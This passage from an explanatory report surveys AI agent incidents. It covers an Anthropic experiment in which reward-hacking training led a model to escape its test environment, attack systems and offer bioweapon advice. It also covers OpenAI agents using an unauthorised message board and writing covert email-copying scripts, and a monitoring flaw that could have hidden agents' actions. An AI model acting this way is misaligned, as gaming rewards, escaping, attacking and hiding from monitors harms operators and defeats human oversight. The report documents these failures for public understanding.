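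An experiment by Anthropic suggests that this kind of training matters. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn rewards. The model became strongly motivated to score well, and in simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It would also give advice on bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. It had not gone so far before the training. Pursuing high scores can therefore produce behaviour that looks like power-seeking, even without a goal of taking over.

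Ordinary safeguards can make a large difference too. In a test OpenAI built of how readily a model would attack infrastructure during the same security exercise, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Developers had removed many of those protections for the tests in which the summer's incidents happened, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often customers would see such conduct.

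### Misconduct that took months to surface

Operators can restrict an AI only after they notice what it has done and understand it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how important this was. They let the tests resume, and the attack followed. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them critical but had discovered them only months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

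Such delays are common. The security company Manifold collected 59 public reports of agents doing harm their operators had not intended, and found a median of 70 days between the first harmful action and its public disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Some of the 70 days went on investigating and repairing systems, so the figure overstates how long the misconduct stayed hidden from operators.

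On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour might stem from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. OpenAI reported no plan behind the scripts, although preparing covert means without using them could look like hedging.

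Some forbidden actions could have gone unnoticed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
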